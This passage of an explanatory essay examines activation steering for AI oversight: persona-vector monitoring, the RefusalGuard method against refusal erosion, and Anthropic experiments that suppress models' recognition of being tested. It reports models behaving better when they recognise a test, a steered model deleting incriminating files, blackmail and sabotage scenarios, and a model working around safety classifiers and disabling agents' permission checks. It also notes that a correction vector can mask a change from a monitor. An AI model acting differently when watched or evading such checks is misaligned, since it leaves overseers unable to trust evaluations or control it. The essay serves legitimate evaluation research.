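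Overseers can add a gate that applies an edit only to certain prompts. Siu and colleagues steered only when a prompt's activations resembled those of prompts that called for the edit. This usually reduced side effects without making the edit less effective, but it worked poorly for bias, where the gate often applied the edit to the wrong prompts. The gate also gives overseers another component to test.

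Neither Siu and colleagues nor Ong and colleagues compare steering with LoRA edits of similar strength, so their results don't show whether steering has more or fewer side effects than changing weights. Keeping an edit separate makes its side effects easier to measure, because an overseer can run each prompt with the edit on and off on the same server. For a merged edit, the same comparison requires a second copy of the whole model.

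### A direction to monitor

Overseers may still gain something from subspaces in particular. If a direction in the activations corresponds to a trait, they can monitor the trait without editing anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes *persona vectors*, which are directions for personality traits. Software can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait, using the usual subtraction of average activations. The uses the book lists include monitoring a trait and suppressing it with a negative steering strength after fine-tuning has accidentally introduced it.

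To monitor a trait, the software takes the dot product of each hidden state with the trait's persona vector and averages the results. If the persona vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the average hidden state is (2, 3), the reading is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 3 = 3.6. If fine-tuning changes the average hidden state to (4, 3), the reading rises to 4.8, which might prompt someone to look at the training data.

Monitoring activations for a shift works the same way whether the shift came from a steering vector, a LoRA or full fine-tuning, and whether or not anyone kept the edit separate. So using activations to detect changes gives no reason to prefer making the changes there.

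Using the same vector for monitoring and correction can hide a change in the model. Subtracting 1.2 times the persona vector from (4, 3) gives (3.28, 2.04), which returns the reading to 3.6. The monitor would then show no change, although the hidden state still isn't (2, 3) and the fine-tuned weights are still in place. If the trait also depends on other directions, it may persist even when the reading is normal. Overseers should take readings both before and after the correction, and check the model's answers too.

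A direction can also become out of date. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, studied this for refusal, which they represent with several directions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only ten harmful examples and found that its activations on harmful requests lined up less and less with the original refusal directions. When they estimated the directions again from the fine-tuned model, those had moved too. A low reading along an old direction might therefore mean that the model has stopped refusing, or partly that it now represents refusal along different directions. Re-estimating the directions after each round of training would help to tell these apart.

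### A subspace that training should leave alone

Asif and Amiri also propose a way to prevent the damage. Their method freezes the model and trains LoReFT edits, but discourages them from moving hidden states along the refusal directions. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto those directions. For each edited token, training adds a penalty proportional to

‖P(Φ(h) − h)‖²

which is the squared length of the part of the edit that lies in the refusal subspace. Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and an edit moves a hidden state from (2, 3) to (4, 4). The change is (2, 1), its refusal part is (2, 0), and the penalty is 4 times a chosen coefficient. Changing the second entry costs nothing.

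They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded after training on the ten harmful examples. The table gives the range over three benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are earlier methods that train a model's internal representations to resist harmful requests.

| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69–75% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 21.5–27% | 73.0% |
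| RepBend | 10.5–14.5% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2% | 67.0% |

The difference in safety is very large, but RefusalGuard was 9 points less accurate than LoRA on school mathematics. Because every training example was harmful, a method could also do well on safety by learning very little from them. The comparison would be easier to interpret if it included the unedited model's mathematics score.

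RefusalGuard's protection seems to come from its penalty rather than from where it acts. It differs from LoRA in both respects, so comparing the first and last rows can't separate their effects. Asif and Amiri also tried ReFT, which edits activations without the penalty, and it quickly damaged refusals, as LoRA did.

Someone could add a similar penalty to LoRA. If a LoRA changes a matrix that writes to the residual stream, its shift is BAx, and training could penalise the squared length of PBAx. Replacing B with (I − P)B would ensure that the shift never has any component along the protected directions. RefusalGuard doesn't guarantee this, because its edits can still enter the subspace if that lowers the main training loss by more than the penalty.

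Inspecting an edit by itself would be more useful with a true lock. If every row of a LoReFT edit's R is orthogonal to every protected direction, the edit can't change the protected coordinates at that layer. An overseer can verify this from two small files without running the model. They can do the same check on the columns of B for a separate LoRA, or on the recovered product BA for a merged one. Full fine-tuning would usually fail the check because it changes a matrix in too many directions.

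Such a guarantee covers only the point where the edit acts. The next layer takes the changed coordinates as input and may produce new changes along the refusal directions. RefusalGuard's penalty has the same gap because it measures the change each edit makes directly, not the downstream effects of earlier edits. Asif and Amiri cite previous work showing that perpendicular directions can still interact when someone intervenes on them.

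Normalisation can also weaken a protected signal even when the edit leaves it unchanged. Suppose again that the first entry carries refusal, and an edit changes (2, 3) to (2, 9). RMSNorm divides the first vector by about 2.55 and the second by about 6.52, so the next layer receives a first entry of 0.78 before the edit and 0.31 after it. An overseer who has verified that the edit left the refusal direction unchanged in the residual stream would therefore still have to test whether the model refuses.

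## If a steered model is a different model, what does testing it show about the original?

Developers sometimes steer a model that they plan to release unsteered. They suppress some internal signal, watch whether the model behaves worse, and draw conclusions about the unedited model. This practice looks unreliable if an activation edit is an architecture change. On that view, the developers have tested a different network and learned nothing about the one customers will use.

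Biologists rely on the same kind of inference. To find out what a region of a rat's brain does, they may destroy it and compare the rat with others that had the same surgery but kept the region. A lesioned rat isn't a normal rat, but if only the lesioned rats get lost in a maze, normal rats probably use that region to find their way.

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than rats because auditors can run the same prompt through the same weights with the edit on and off. If they always take the most probable next token, almost none of the difference between the runs is due to chance. If the edit acts only at layer 20, the later layers are still the original model's, so the steered run shows how those layers respond to the altered hidden states. This is true whether the edit counts as new architecture or, folded into a bias, as a weight edit.

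This reply supports the causal claim that the original model's later layers respond to a certain direction. Auditors usually want to predict what the model will do after release. To do that, they must also assume that moving from a test to real use would change the hidden states in roughly the way the edit does.

### Steering against the recognition of a test

Auditors most need this inference for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well partly because a scenario looks like a test, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was in a test.

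One response is to steer the model until it no longer treats the test as a test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. Heidari and colleagues report that Hua and Qin's team found that changing activations can weaken evaluation-aware behaviour and move a model's outputs towards those it gives in deployment. The team computed the steering direction in the usual way, as the average difference in activations over 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

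Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several such experiments in system cards, the reports it releases with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 artificial *honeypots*, scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in them, but more than 80% of the time its output included a statement that it was in a test.

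The researchers then inhibited 14 directions, one at a time, by steering against them at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers chose four of these features because their activation on misalignment tests had grown during training, and found the other six by less systematic searches, for example among features active when the model mentioned a test. The remaining four directions came from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with an AI having a conversation with a user.

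Inhibiting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Inhibiting some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of the honeypots. In one scenario, the unsteered model had refused to delete incriminating files without mentioning a test. With the testing-versus-conversation vector inhibited, the model did its routine work and then deleted them. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that the model had originally refused partly because it recognised the test, even though it never said so. It adds that the steered model didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual for misaligned behaviour in these scenarios, so the edit may simply have damaged its reasoning.

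For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some training material that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness, then repeated the experiment with autoencoder features and prompt-pair vectors. It steered at the middle layer, at 0.25 times the average length of an activation there. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used only four prompt-pair vectors and steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1. In both experiments, two of the prompt-pair vectors were built from Hua and colleagues' prompts.

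The table compares the results with those for random vectors. In the audits, another model plays the user or sets up a scenario over many turns, and a grader scores how Claude behaves.

| Model and test | Inhibiting evaluation-awareness vectors | Inhibiting random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, honeypots | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, audits | Several vectors increased concerning behaviour | Well below the strongest of these effects |
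| Opus 4.5, audits | Misaligned behaviour rose modestly | A similar but weaker rise |
| Opus 4.5, blackmail scenario | A slight rise for some vectors | No rise |
| Opus 4.5, deception and flattery | Several vectors made scores worse, some made them better | Sometimes changes of similar size |
| Opus 4.6, audits | A moderate rise for one vector of four | Much smaller changes |
| Opus 4.6, blackmail, sabotage and framing for crimes | Near zero | Near zero |

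The effect also depends heavily on the scenario. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned that it was being tested, and steering produced only one or a few misaligned actions. In a test about financial crimes, steering produced none.

### The dose

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the text. For the two Opus models, it chose roughly the largest strength that kept garbled or strange outputs negligible. Strong steering makes sense when the aim is to find out whether bad behaviour exists. To predict ordinary behaviour, auditors would want a strength that moves the hidden state about as far as the change from a test to real use would. The two strengths may differ greatly, since Shih and colleagues found that effective steering vectors could be dozens of times longer than the natural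 change.

A prompt-pair vector has a rough natural scale, the length of the difference before rescaling. Suppose activations have an average length of 100, and the "testing" and "conversation" prompts differ by a vector of length 5. A strength of 0.25 then adds a vector of length 25, five times the natural difference. The Opus cards give strengths relative to the average activation, so readers can't tell how many times larger than the natural difference the added vectors were. The natural scale is rough because a whole realistic task might change the hidden state more than one sentence does.

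The strength of 0.1 for Opus 4.6 is lower than the 0.25 for Opus 4.5, but steering can accumulate because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. If ten layers each received the same vector at a strength of 0.1, and nothing cancelled it, the total would be as long as an average activation. Steering at every layer also weakens the comparison with a lesion, because it leaves no unedited layers to respond to a single change. Comparing the model with steering on and off is still a fair experiment, but it is harder to say which part of the original it tests.

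Auditors can learn more by testing several steering strengths. Suppose that doubling the strength twice raises the rate of misaligned actions from 2% to 4% and then 8%. That pattern would support estimating the rate at lower, more natural strengths. If misaligned actions appeared only just below the strength at which the text falls apart, damage to the model would be a more likely explanation. The system cards don't give such curves for misaligned actions. Sonnet 4.5 was steered less strongly in the audits than in the honeypots, but these are different tests, so their results don't form a curve.

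Heidari and colleagues steered open models with the direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, at strengths from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At −1 or 1, the added vector is as long as an average activation. Another model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test. Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating by up to about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and the model gave empty answers at many settings.

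These results show that the direction can influence what some models write about being tested. They are less useful for judging Anthropic's audits, which steer the other way. Steering away from evaluation could hardly lower the ratings, because the unsteered models already scored close to 0. The experiment also didn't measure whether the models behaved worse.

### What random vectors can rule out

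These audits use random vectors as a control, and the honeypot experiment on Sonnet 4.5 passes this check well. Anthropic inhibited ten random autoencoder features on the same 100 prompts, about 1,000 responses in total, and found no misaligned actions. A misaligned action rate of 8–9% is therefore very unlikely to be a general effect of steering at that strength. But the random features matched the length of the other autoencoder features, while the prompt-pair vectors varied in length. The vector used when the model deleted files therefore had no control of exactly equal length.

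The evidence from Opus 4.5 is weaker. Random features had some of the same effect in the audits, and Anthropic concludes that part of the increase, but probably not all, came from pushing the model into unusual states. For instance, if inhibiting an evaluation vector raised a score by 3 points and a random vector raised it by 2, only about 1 point would be specific to evaluation awareness. On deception and flattery, random vectors sometimes had as much effect as the chosen ones. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness is unlikely to affect those scores severely. That seems reasonable, but the data would also fit if the vectors failed to capture evaluation awareness.

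For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the control vectors the same way as the real ones, but from pairs of neutral sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These are better controls than arbitrary directions because they include any effects of the subtraction itself. In the audits, only the testing-versus-conversation vector clearly differed from the controls. The two vectors made from Hua and colleagues' prompts had much smaller effects, although they supposedly represent the same concept.

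The successful vector may have worked because it better captures the recognition of a test. It might also make a model more inclined to go along with whoever is giving the instructions, because steering away from "testing" in this pair means steering towards "having a conversation with a user". That would be consistent with the largest increases being in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (instructions from whoever deploys the model).

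Random vectors can't rule this out, because steering along a related concept might have a much larger effect than steering in a random direction, as in Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment. Auditors could add control vectors for general suspicion, conversational tone and willingness to follow instructions, all at the same size.

### Whether release would change the same thing

A specific, well-controlled effect can still give a wrong prediction. Suppose a model takes a harmful action whenever

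temptation − t − c

is above 0, where t measures how much the situation resembles a test and c how suspicious the request looks. In a test with temptation 3, t = 2 and c = 4, the total is −3 and the model refuses. In real use t falls to 0, the total is −1, and the model still refuses. But a steering vector that lowers both t and c by 2 gives 3 − 0 − 2 = 1. The steered model takes the harmful action, and the auditors raise a false alarm.

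Anthropic can't rule out that its vectors for Sonnet 4.5 combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thinks this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to encode it. This offers some reassurance about the prompt pairs, but is less convincing for "Fake or suspicious content", one of the features with the broadest effects in the audits. A model less sensitive to suspicious content might help with fraud more readily, whether or not it recognises a test.

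Anthropic gives two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. One is that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. The other is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this when the request came from a real criminal. Similarly, a bank clerk who gets an odd request to move money might wonder whether it is a training exercise, and that thought could make the clerk more careful even when the request is real.

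Auditors could help decide between these interpretations without steering the model. They could measure the unmodified model's activations along the testing-versus-conversation direction during real attempts at misuse and during matched tests. If the readings are similar, the signal is also present in deployment, and suppressing it makes the test less realistic. If the readings are much lower in real use, the steered result deserves more weight as a prediction of behavior in deployment.

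An edit can also change too little. With temptation 3, t = 2 and c = 2, the same formula gives a total of −1 in the test. If steering lowers t only to 1.5, the total is −0.5 and the model still refuses. In real use, where t is 0, the total would be 1 and the model would not refuse, so the steered test would be falsely reassuring.

Something like this may have happened with Opus 4.6. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested, using an *activation oracle*, a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 tokens from each response in the blackmail scenario and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the oracle's descriptions suggested an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of a test. It also greatly reduced unspoken awareness, but this remained fairly common. The near-zero rate of blackmail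 under steering therefore doesn't establish what the model would do if it were unaware of being tested.

The counting rule may exaggerate what remained. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, about 64% of responses would have at least one false mention among 50 tokens. A comparison with ordinary conversations would show how often this happens.

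### Evidence from the unsteered model

If a direction that affects behaviour under steering also matters in normal operation, its natural variation should correlate with the unsteered model's behaviour. Anthropic checked this on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version mentioned tests so often that too few responses without such mentions remained. It sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots and measured the four features that had grown during training. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished misaligned from aligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. The link was even weaker when the features were measured on the prompts alone.

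This is the system cards' strongest evidence about the original model, because the growth of the features in training, the steering and the unsteered measurements all support the same conclusion. But Anthropic says the features account for only a small part of the variation in behaviour, so they aren't enough on their own to predict the size of the effect in the released model from the steered model's 8–9%.

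Heidari and colleagues found less agreement between methods. In all six of their models, projecting activations onto the direction separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones fairly well at the best layer. But models weren't much more likely to mention a test when a prompt's projection was more evaluation-like. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six the strongest correlation was no higher than for random directions. Yet in the four models they steered, the same direction could change what the models wrote. An auditor who had only the steering result might have assumed that the direction was much more closely related to what the models write without steering.

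Results may also not carry over from one stage of training to the next. Steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 than on the final one, and the earlier version in some cases misbehaved more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4. In Heidari and colleagues' Olmo models, the direction hardly changed after the first stage of fine-tuning, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between later stages, but the 32-billion-parameter model's response to steering became stronger again in the last stage. An audit of an intermediate version would have found almost the same direction but a different effect, so auditors need to repeat the experiment on the version that will be released.

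The most direct way to check how the original model behaves is to monitor it in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model did things like work around safety classifiers or start other agents with their permission checks switched off. These observations don't require inferring the original model's behavior from a steered model's.

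Monitoring covers only situations that have already come up and behaviour that the monitors notice. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Steered tests can cover dangerous situations before they arise. Auditors could make these tests more credible by recording, before release, the kinds of misbehaviour that steering revealed and how often they expect each one, then comparing those predictions with what monitoring finds.
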